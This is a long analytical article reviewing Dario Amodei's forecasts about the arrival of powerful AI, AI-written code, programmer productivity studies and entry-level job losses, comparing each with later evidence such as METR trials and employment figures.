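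Other critics accepted the definition but disputed what would follow. The economist Tyler Cowen had written a response to the essay, and Amodei took him to believe that AI would change the world radically, but over 50 or 100 years. Earlier technologies support that caution. Computers took a long time to show up in productivity statistics, and many poor countries still lack older technologies. Amodei told Fridman that he had some sympathy for this view but thought the timescale was too long. He expected resistance to give way "gradually and then all at once". In big companies and governments, he kept meeting a few people who saw where AI was heading, and they made little progress until they could point to a competitor that had adopted it.

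Others, on the opposite side, thought five to ten years was far too slow. They reason that AI will repeatedly build better AI, so that the world will have every possible technology within days of the first superhuman model. Some commenters on the essay had argued that such systems could also produce vast amounts of energy. Amodei replied that this missed the point, because new hardware takes time to make, experiments on living things take time to run, and chaotic systems are hard to predict. Even a huge increase in intelligence might extend economic forecasts only slightly. AI that respects human laws will also have to go through clinical trials. He admitted that the five to ten years were "just an instinct".

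Amodei's replies to both sides are reasonable, but they defend his view of how fast change would come after powerful AI exists. Powerful AI could still arrive in 2026 even if Cowen is entirely right about the 50 years.

### January 2025: Davos and DeepSeek

On 21 January 2025 Amodei spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*, which reprints part of an Ars Technica report, quotes his answer. He did not know exactly when AI systems would be "better than humans at almost everything", or whether it would be in 2027. He thought it "plausible it could be longer than that", but he did not think it would be "a whole bunch longer".

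Reporters turned this into "within two to three years", which from that date means by January 2027 or January 2028. Windows Central used the same interval. Slashdot used "Shortly After 2027" in its headline, which is later than most of that range but closer to the answer quoted in the article, that 2027 is possible and a somewhat later date is quite plausible. Windows Central contrasted the forecast with reports that the top labs had hit a roadblock, and quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who saw "no evidence that the scaling laws have begun to stop". Schmidt expected two or three more "turns of the crank" in five years, which sounds slower than Amodei's forecast, but he didn't say how capable each turn would make the models.

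The threshold at Davos also differed from the essay's. "Almost all humans at almost everything" drops the comparison with Nobel laureates, but it is broader in one way, because "everything" could include manual work, which the essay's definition of powerful AI does not require. Kowatek's *Anthropic chief says AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"*, a copy of the Ars Technica report, reports that he went on to discuss AI and robots that could replace all human labour, and what people would then do for income and self-respect. He did not say whether he expected the robots on the same schedule as the software.

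Later that month he became more definite, writing that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The forecast appeared in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a personal essay aimed at American policymakers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a lower cost, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen by about 17%. Amodei argued that American limits on selling advanced chips to China mattered more than ever, though some people had concluded that the limits had failed. He wrote that AI of the kind he predicted would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

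This is a central estimate, unlike the sentence in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but it is still a little ambiguous. "Most likely" could mean that the chance of arrival in those two years was above 50%, or only that no other two-year period was more likely. In the example with a median of 2029, no single year was more likely than 2027, although the forecaster gave only a 25% chance of arrival by the end of that year. Most readers would take Amodei to mean above 50%, and he said nothing to suggest otherwise.

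The essay also comes closer than his earlier statements to deriving a date from scaling. He suggested that a tenfold increase in training scale might match the difference in skill between an undergraduate and a PhD. He also guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year, a figure that seems to include improvements in hardware. At constant spending, a tenfold gain would then take log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. If spending also tripled every year, the yearly gain would be twelvefold and the same step would take about 11 months. That is close to the one step a year he had roughly estimated for Fridman.

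The calculation depends heavily on the link between a factor of ten and an academic degree, which Amodei mentioned in passing and qualified with "may". It also does not show how many further factors of ten separate a PhD from a Nobel Prize. At the faster rate, two would take a little under two years and five would take more than four.

He was also optimistic because labs had begun in 2024 to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and were still spending little on it. He wrote that raising the budget for this stage from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were now working to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. Because the technique was at an early stage, it could keep progress fast for a while even if gains from text prediction slowed. However, it worked best on problems with answers that a computer can check, a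 much narrower range than the "almost all things" in his forecast.

In the essay, Amodei argued that if China obtained millions of chips by 2026–2027, the world would have two AI superpowers, and that if it did not, the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead. He expected Chinese chips to stay well behind for some time. An early date strengthens the case for export controls, because it leaves China less time to build its own chip industry. Nothing suggests he chose the date for that reason, since he had been naming the same years for months. But the essay omits the "mild delay" he thought most likely in November and does not mention running out of data.

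Amodei also did not distinguish between two thresholds, as he would again fail to do in New Delhi. A model could meet the standard of "almost all humans", like that of "most humans", in a skilled field without matching the professionals. But a few lines later he described the powerful models that the United States and China might both have as "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". He evidently meant the higher threshold throughout, and used "almost all humans" as a plainer way to say so.

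### February and March 2025: Paris and the White House

Anthropic published the next two forecasts, one in Amodei's name and one in its own. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the summit before New Delhi's in the same series, Anthropic posted a statement from Amodei on its website, written throughout as "we". He called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted governments to do more to keep democracies in the lead, deal with security risks and prepare for economic disruption.

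In the statement, Amodei wrote that AI would be like a new country of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". This is the only forecast of the period that gives a latest date. He gave no particular probability for 2026 or 2027, but "almost certainly" implies a high one by the end of 2030. If it means 95%, then the chance of a longer wait, including the hundred-year delay he had mentioned to Fridman, was at most 5%.

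The parenthesis makes the forecast much easier to test. If 2030 ends without anything like a country of geniuses, Amodei will have been wrong, and he couldn't be defended on the grounds that he had only named an earliest date. The forecast is still broad enough that someone with a median of 2029 could agree with all of it.

At least one news outlet made the forecast sound firmer. Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns*, another copied news report, has a headline in which AI "will match 'country of geniuses' by 2026". The article gives 2026 or 2027, but it also begins with the claim that AI "will" reach this level within two years. Both omit "possibly", and the headline also omits 2027.

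The statement carries Amodei's name and uses his phrase, so it counts as his own forecast. But it is written as "we", so it also states the company's position, and colleagues may have helped choose wording such as "almost certainly". His personal essays, written as "I", are slightly better evidence of what he believed.

Anthropic's own forecast was firmer. In a March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the company put the arrival of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, whereas the Paris statement had left room for five years. As Patel later quoted it, the forecast described systems with "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" that could also use the interfaces open to people doing digital work and interface with the physical world. "Matching or exceeding" is slightly easier to meet than the essay's "smarter than",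 but the description is otherwise close to the essay's, and Amodei told Patel that it came from there. Patel introduced it as something Anthropic had predicted "we will have". Amodei did not correct him, but he answered with what he called his own hunch.

Patel objected that Anthropic did not act as though it believed the date. He argued that a system that could do everything a Nobel laureate can would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so a company expecting one within a year or so should be buying all the computing power it could get. Amodei had recently been stressing that Anthropic bought more cautiously than its rivals.

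Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in money. Customers might take one, two, or at a stretch five years to start paying trillions of dollars. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to commit to computing power long before it knows how much revenue it will have. If it bought enough for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and earned $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

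That is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. When a small error in timing is fatal, it makes sense for a company to buy fewer chips than its best guess would suggest. But this also means that outsiders can infer little from Anthropic's spending about how confident the company was. A firm that expected powerful AI in early 2027 but feared customers would be slow to adopt it could buy the same number of chips as a firm that expected it in 2030.

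Amodei also spoke that month at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He made a much shorter-range forecast there about computer code, a narrower subject than general ability.

### April 2025: back to an earliest date

In April 2025 Amodei returned to cautious wording. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a personal essay addressed to researchers, companies and governments, he wrote that "we could have" AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses "as soon as 2026 or 2027". This wording gives an earliest date. He introduced the sentence with "As I've written elsewhere", though he had also written elsewhere that those years were the most likely.

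The essay is about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Developers train these models rather than program their behaviour line by line, so they often cannot explain why a model does what it does. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Amodei hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan, which would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power before a company released it. He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

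Together, the two forecasts imply that if the country of geniuses arrived in 2026 or 2027, it would come three to nine years before a reliable way of examining it. Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be completely ignorant of how such systems work.

An earliest date is the right one for this argument, because it can make sense to prepare for something that probably won't happen, as people do when they insure a house against fire. Someone who gave powerful AI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2027 could still agree with everything Amodei asked for, including more research, rules on disclosing safety practices and limits on chip exports. But the argument about China and chips depends on something closer to a central estimate, because it describes what the world will look like in particular years.

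Anthropic's own target was earlier than Amodei's bet. He reported that the company aimed by 2027 to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems". This was a goal rather than a forecast, and detecting most problems is a lower standard than a dependable scan, but the date suggests that the company was planning for powerful AI to arrive near the early end of the range. Amodei wrote that a lead of even one or two years over China could decide whether the tools for examining powerful AI were ready when it arrived.

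## Forecasts about code and jobs that can already be checked

Nobody will know until the end of 2030 whether Amodei was right that a country of geniuses would "almost certainly" exist by then. In 2025 and early 2026 he also made forecasts about the narrower subjects of computer code and office jobs, and the deadlines for some have already passed. These forecasts look easier to check because people can count lines of code and employees, though the answer depends heavily on which ones they count.

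### Writing 90% of the code

Amodei made his best-known forecast about code on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank. He said a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, or between June and September 2025, and that in twelve months, by March 2026, "we may be in a world" where AI writes practically all code. He worded the first prediction more confidently ("I think we'll be there") than the second. He gave no probability for either, although a few minutes earlier he had said he was 70 or 80% confident that models would match Nobel laureates within two to four years.

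Amodei didn't say whether he meant all the world's code or only the code at companies like Anthropic. He also didn't say whether to count every line a model produces, including scripts that someone runs once and deletes, or only merged code, which engineers have accepted into a shared codebase.

If he meant everyone's code, he was wrong. Soon after the six months ended, the technology news site The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but Fortune (2026) reported a similar range in January, about 20% to 40% at most businesses other than Anthropic.

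About seven months after making the forecast, Amodei defended it to Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied "on many teams", though not uniformly.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed even this narrower claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the company's merged code and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful script would bring the figure closer to 90%. Redwood Research expected Anthropic to reach 90% of merged code 9 to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026.

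Anthropic may have got there near the start of that range. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of its programming tool Claude Code, wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). He had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months, and had submitted 49 sets of changes in two days. Cherny was praising his own product and did not explain how he had measured AI's share of the code. If he was right, then at Anthropic Amodei's firmer forecast came true late and his more tentative one, that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026, came true early.

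In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many users of its models. That was a fair description by then, but when he told Benioff earlier that it was "absolutely true", he was probably wrong. He also told Patel he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", but he had made it eleven months before. The error makes his forecast look slightly better, because it would move the deadline from September to about December 2025.

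*Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, returned to the forecast a year later. The blogger had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it, but concluded that AI might well be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code. He thought Amodei's mistake was to make it sound as though AI would write what programmers would otherwise have written, when much of the new code was for apps and services that nobody would have built before. Suppose a company's programmers write 1,000 lines a week, and AI then adds 9,000 lines of small tools that the company would never have paid for. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmers have as much work as before.

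### From lines of code to engineers' jobs

Amodei complained to Patel that people had taken him to mean that companies would soon need 90% fewer software engineers. He called the share of lines "a very weak criterion" and described a scale on which it was only the beginning:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100% of the lines.
3. AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
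4. AI does 100% of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He expected all five steps to happen and thought the industry was moving through them "super fast". He said engineers could have work even at the fourth step, because they could take on new tasks such as managing the AI.

A hypothetical project shows how AI can write most of the code without making an engineer much more productive. A clinic wants an app that lets patients rebook their appointments, and an engineer working without AI needs 100 hours to make it. The engineer spends 30 of those hours writing code and the other 70 finding out what the clinic wants, designing the app, testing it, passing a security review and connecting it to the clinic's records. If AI writes 90% of the lines, the engineer writes the rest in three hours and spends seven more instructing the model and reading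 its work. The project then takes 80 hours, which makes the engineer 1.25 times as productive.

Writing perfect code instantly would not help much more, because the other 70 hours would remain. Amodei mentioned this limit, known as Amdahl's law, to Patel. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. With f at 0.3, even an infinite s makes the whole only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

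At the third step AI does 90% of everything, and the app takes the engineer 10 hours. Whether engineers then lose their jobs depends on how many apps clinics order. If clinics order the same number as before, they need 90% fewer hours of engineering. If apps become so cheap that clinics order ten times as many, they need as many hours as before. The last step on Amodei's scale is therefore partly a forecast about how much software people want, which no test of a model can measure.

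Patel made a similar objection using the example of compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for the machine. Compilers already write all of those instructions, yet nobody concludes that they have automated programming. He also asked where all the new software was if AI had made engineers so productive. Amodei answered that the gains would come very fast but not instantly, because a company has to change its permissions, procedures and old programs before it benefits.

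Data from companies that track software projects suggest that some of the extra code is piling up at the later stages of development. CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests code, analysed 28 million runs across thousands of teams. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, activity had risen by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch, the version from which it releases software, had fallen by 7%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a similar pattern in the analytics firm Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. In May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review times, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster than their output.

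### Timing programmers with and without AI

The best-known experiment on AI and programming found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran in the first half of 2025. The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

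The team measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers had expected an S of −24%, and afterwards they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that took two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it, while the developers thought it had taken about an hour and 36 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had been further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%.

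The developers in the study knew their code extremely well, and their projects had high standards for accepting changes, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI was useless to programmers in general. The more lasting result is that the developers misjudged the effect of tools they had just used by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

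When Patel raised the study in February 2026, Amodei didn't dispute it. He said the gains within Anthropic were "really unambiguous", because the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and could see the results in new models every few months. This only partly answers the study, since the developers in the trial were confident too, and a company can release better models for many reasons, including having more chips. Amodei also estimated that coding models were speeding up the work overall by only 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. By his own account, AI was making little difference to Anthropic's overall pace around the time his 90% forecast was due to come true.

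METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) reported the results in February. AI now seemed to save the returning developers 18% of their time (confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% loss) and the new ones 4% (from a 15% saving to a 9% loss), though both intervals include zero.

Both figures probably understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how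 much.

Surveys give much higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Both can be true if people use AI to speed through tasks of little value, such as building a polished dashboard for data that few people will look at. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The slowdown measured in early 2025 involved older models, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, including those of people at Anthropic.

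### January 2026: the whole of an engineer's work

On a January 2026 panel in Davos, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Amodei said "we might be six to 12 months away" from models doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end. That threshold is further along his scale, around the third and fourth steps, and the window runs from July 2026 to January 2027. He hedged the forecast with "I don't know" and "might". A few weeks later he gave a longer estimate, telling Patel that end-to-end coding was one or two years away, or early 2027 to early 2028, though he also said that "we're already almost there".

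Amodei's Davos forecast mattered because his forecast for general ability depended on it. He expected models that were good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation sooner. That part of his argument has held up well. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution has grown well beyond the 15% to 20% Amodei estimated in February, although he was guessing at productivity and METR was measuring how fast models improve.

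The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included, according to Lorica. Outsiders also cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

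A doubled pace doesn't show what share of the engineers' work the models do. Amodei said in Davos that AI can't speed up every part of the loop, since factories still have to make the chips and training a model takes time. Progress at Anthropic could double if models did half the engineering and people were still busy with the rest, or if models did all of it but researchers had to wait for experiments to finish.

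Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave more direct evidence in July 2026, just as the window opened. He wrote that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any job in the US Labor Department's list of occupations, and that complex work still depended on people to direct the AI and catch its errors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported this in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory relied on records of what people ask Claude to do, which can lag behind what it can do, and models have improved since. With about a month of the window left, "most" is plausible for engineers at Anthropic, who had largely stopped writing code by hand a year earlier. There is no good evidence yet for "all" at Anthropic, and even less at ordinary companies.

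### Half of entry-level office jobs

Amodei's best-known forecast about employment appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025. Axios paraphrased him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. He named technology, finance, law and consulting as fields at risk, and accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming.

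Amodei's wording has since become milder. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he recalled predicting that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and left out the unemployment figure. A footnote to the same essay uses "disrupt" instead. These verbs set different thresholds, because AI can disrupt a job without wiping it out. For example, a junior lawyer's employer might use AI for most of her document review and give her clients to look after instead.

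That footnote also explains why replacing half of the most junior office workers could take as long as five years, even though Amodei thought AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. He explained that many of the social consequences of powerful AI "may take a few years longer to occur" than the technology itself. For example, if powerful AI arrives in January 2028, a large bank might need a year to approve it and another to reorganise its departments, so its trainees would not lose their jobs until 2030. Some jobs could also go before powerful AI exists, at the early end of the range, because AI doesn't need to outdo Nobel laureates to do a trainee's work.

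The explanation is coherent, but it means that employment figures alone can't show whether the technology has arrived, which is also true of the New Delhi forecast. The length of the delay is also a guess. In the essay, Amodei expected slow adoption to "merely buy us time", because new companies built around AI could overtake established ones that were slow to use it.

Economists usually reply that workers displaced by machines find other work. Amodei agrees that this happened in farming, which once employed 90% of Americans. While machines did part of the work, farmers produced and earned more, and when machines did nearly all of it, people moved to factories and later to offices. He expects AI to be different partly because it is advancing on many kinds of mental work at once. A graduate who can't find a job in finance can normally try consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but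 AI may be learning to do all three. It also improves quickly at whatever it does badly, so the leftover tasks that usually keep people employed may not last.

McCrory doubts the last point. He describes AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged", meaning that models remain weak at some tasks while excelling at others that look similar. If these weaknesses persist, people will keep the parts of their jobs that AI can't do, and may become more productive at them. The disagreement probably depends mainly on how quickly AI companies can fix the weaknesses.

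Lichtenberg reports that Amodei moderated his view in May 2026 and hardened it again in June. In May he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". But Amodei had already expressed both ideas at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said there that AI would make programmers more productive as long as some pieces of the work were left for them, which is the stage his May remark describes. He also said that AI would eventually take over those pieces, which is the stage his June remark describes.

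### The employment figures so far

American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, well below 10%. McCrory, who works at Amodei's company, found that unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. The unemployment rate can miss the group Amodei was talking about, though, because a graduate who stays at university when nobody is hiring doesn't count as unemployed. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs.

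Lichtenberg reports that McCrory considered the softer hiring consistent with Stanford research on "canaries in the coal mine", workers whose troubles may be an early warning for everyone else. McCrory also noted that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth through 2034 for occupations such as technical writing, data entry and customer support. That forecast is much milder than Amodei's and covers a longer period.

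Weaker hiring can have causes other than AI. The moderator of the Davos panel, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said the studies she had seen attributed the rise in American unemployment to overhiring after the pandemic. Amodei replied, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, that AI had not been affecting employment when he made his forecast, but that he was perhaps now seeing the beginnings of an effect in software. He expected Anthropic to need fewer junior staff one day, and then fewer intermediate staff. Comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs, as McCrory did for unemployment, helps separate AI's effect from a general slowdown. But exposed jobs may also differ in other ways, such as how much higher interest rates hurt them.

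None of this refutes the forecast, which has until May 2030 to come true, and Amodei said the damage would begin with the youngest workers. But the effects are still much smaller than he predicted. Slower hiring alone has a limited effect. If people keep leaving entry-level jobs at the usual rate and hiring stays 20% below its old level, the number of jobs will gradually fall to 80% of what it was and stay there. To halve the number of jobs without layoffs, firms would have to cut hiring by at least half and keep it there.

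## January and February 2026: what he said in the weeks before New Delhi

In addition to his forecasts about code and jobs, Amodei predicted when AI would outdo people at nearly all mental work. In the month before New Delhi, he discussed this prediction on stage in Davos, argued for it in an essay on the risks of AI, and gave probabilities for it in the interview that Patel published on 13 February, six days before the speech.

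### Amodei and Hassabis in Davos

Amodei shared the Davos panel with Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The moderator, Minton Beddoes, reminded Amodei that he had told her in Paris a year earlier to expect a Nobel-level model, able to do everything a human could, by 2026 or 2027, and asked whether he stood by that. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he replied that he didn't think the prediction would turn out to be "that far off". He said he could easily see such a model taking a few years but found it very hard to see it taking longer. Later he said that AI better than humans at everything might be one to two years away, "maybe a little longer than that".

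Hassabis, also in Paris, had given a 50% chance that a system with all of humanity's cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He said he was still on about the same timeline, and later called it five to ten years. The two don't quite match, because the end of the decade was only about five years away, which puts his 50% chance at the early end of his own range. Either way, he expected to wait several years longer than Amodei did.

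Some of that gap comes from the two men's different thresholds. Hassabis counts working robots as part of AGI, while Amodei's definition of powerful AI doesn't require a body. Hassabis also stressed that AI must learn to come up with the question or theory itself. He called this the highest level of scientific creativity and much harder than solving problems people have already posed. He thought AI might need "one or two missing ingredients" to get there.

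Most of the remaining disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. People in the field call doing this without human help "closing the loop." Amodei said on stage that he and Hassabis differed mainly on how fast that happens in coding.

Two people could agree on how much progress is still needed to reach powerful AI and still give very different dates, if they disagree about how much AI will speed up the work. Suppose, for example, that powerful AI is six years away at the present rate of progress, which is well within Hassabis's range. If AI's help doubles the rate every year, developers make one year's worth of progress in the first year, two in the second and the remaining three in nine months, so powerful AI arrives in under three years.

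Hassabis thought the loop could close in coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check an answer. He was less sure about the natural sciences, because a chemist may have to make a new compound to test a prediction about it. In some fields, he said, closing the loop might require AGI, in which case self-improvement could not be what produces AGI in those fields. Amodei did not answer this directly, though he conceded that it was "really hard to predict" how much the loop would speed things up.

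When Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines." He was expressing a preference, though he added that Hassabis might be right and he might be wrong. Minton Beddoes suggested that Amodei could just slow down. He answered that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. His forecast of one to two years therefore assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down.

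### The argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei published his essay on the risks of AI on Monday 26 January. He gave powerful AI "a decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few. Fortune (2026) reported only the shorter interval and presented it as the earliest date, writing that such systems "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years".

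The first of his two brief reasons was that models had improved steadily. He wrote that public opinion swings every few months between the view that AI has hit a wall and the view that a breakthrough will change everything, but that progress has been smooth throughout. Three years earlier, models had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Now they were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI. If this exponential improvement continued, he wrote, it "cannot possibly" take more than a few years for AI to be better than humans at essentially everything.

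That sentence is less absolute than it sounds, because its prediction depends on the trend continuing. Amodei wrote in the same sentence that this was not certain, though a ten-year record supported it. Someone who accepted his reasoning but gave the trend a 70% chance of continuing would have to give AI at least a 70% chance of overtaking people within a few years, but would not have to go higher.

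He also wrote that models get predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill "we are able to measure". The qualification is sensible, but it leaves out skills that nobody can score well, such as judging which scientific question is worth ten years' work. The ingredients Hassabis considers missing are skills of that kind.

Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could complete tasks that take people about four hours, with a 50% success rate. Powerful AI has to work alone for days or weeks. Going from four hours to a 40-hour working week takes log₂(40/4), or about 3.3 doublings, and reaching four such weeks takes about 5.3. If task length doubled every four months, models would manage a week's work after 13 months and four weeks' work after 21. If it doubled every six months, they would take 20 and 32 months. Those timelines are close to Amodei's,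 but they assume a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept for a month of unsupervised work.

His other reason was that AI was helping to build its successors. It was writing much of Anthropic's code and "already substantially accelerating" the company's work on the next generation of models. He thought the current generation might be only one to two years from building the next one autonomously.

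This is the same interval he gave for powerful AI, so it is hard to tell how much the closed loop contributes to the forecast. If AI starts to build its successors alone in early 2028, that can't have done much to bring about powerful AI by then. The short forecast depends on either a big speed-up from AI that still works under human direction, or a very quick final step once humans are no longer involved.

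In February, Amodei estimated to Patel that the speed-up from AI was 15% to 20%, which is a modest amount to call substantial. Patel asked why, if AI was helping to build AI, the leading companies kept changing places every few months and the one with the best coding model didn't pull away. Amodei said the effect had been too small to matter until recently, but compared it to a snowball and said it might grow to 25% and then 40%. His answer explains why no company had a runaway lead, but the future growth is still a guess.

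The essay also contains plenty of doubt. Near the beginning, Amodei warned that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine". In a footnote to that sentence, he wrote that he had gained "increasing confidence" that AI would surpass human ability across the board, though some uncertainty remained. He didn't say how confident he had been before or had become.

### The odds he gave Patel

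Amodei gave the missing figures in his interview with Patel. He began by saying that he was most surprised by how few people recognised "how close we are to the end of the exponential", a phrase Matthan evidently echoed in New Delhi. Patel said that nobody he argued with still doubted that AGI would come this century. He asked why Amodei thought a human-like agent was one year away and not ten, when a sceptic might look at the progress since 2012 and expect one by 2035.

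Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years at 90%, and said it was hard to go much higher in such an unpredictable world. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to disasters that could delay everything by a decade, such as turmoil inside several AI companies at once, or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroyed the chip factories. He attributed the other half to a doubt about the technology itself.

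Amodei's doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning requires a way to check whether the model succeeded. Programs can be tested and sums have right answers, but no one can score thousands of attempts at a Mars mission. Amodei's examples of the harder kind of task were planning such a mission, making a basic discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing technique) and writing a novel. He was "almost certain" that there was a reliable path to these abilities, but he thought this was where he was most likely to be wrong on a ten-year scale.

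Patel took the distinction between tasks with and without clear feedback as a bad sign. People get better at both, so if models needed checkable answers, perhaps they were not really generalising. Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw a good deal of transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. In the bad scenario, models would do everything that can be verified and many things that can't, but never quite all of them.

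He had explained earlier in the interview why he expected the transfer to continue. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other text, whereas GPT-2 did after learning from a broad sample of the web. He remembered giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen the task in that form. He expected reinforcement learning to generalise similarly as companies extended it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

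The comparison with GPT-2 is encouraging but limited. GPT-2's developers could broaden the training data because any text can be used to train next-word prediction. Broadening reinforcement learning to include scientific taste requires a way to reward it, which is the original difficulty. Amodei gave Patel no measurements of the transfer that Anthropic had seen.

Hassabis had the same worry in Davos. He gave the difficulty of checking answers in the natural sciences as a main reason to expect a wait of five to ten years, while Amodei lowered his confidence in a ten-year forecast by about 5% because of it. The problem also matters a great deal to the definition of powerful AI, since Amodei had required it to write extremely good novels and to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in biology. A model with every verifiable skill and no others would transform software engineering but would not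 meet that definition.

Patel then tried to get a date by asking when an AI would be as good as one of his video editors after six months of learning what he and his audience like. Amodei thought the country of geniuses could do the job by reading Patel's past interviews, the audience's comments and the history of edits, and by asking his staff questions. Models would first have to master using a computer. He recalled their scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

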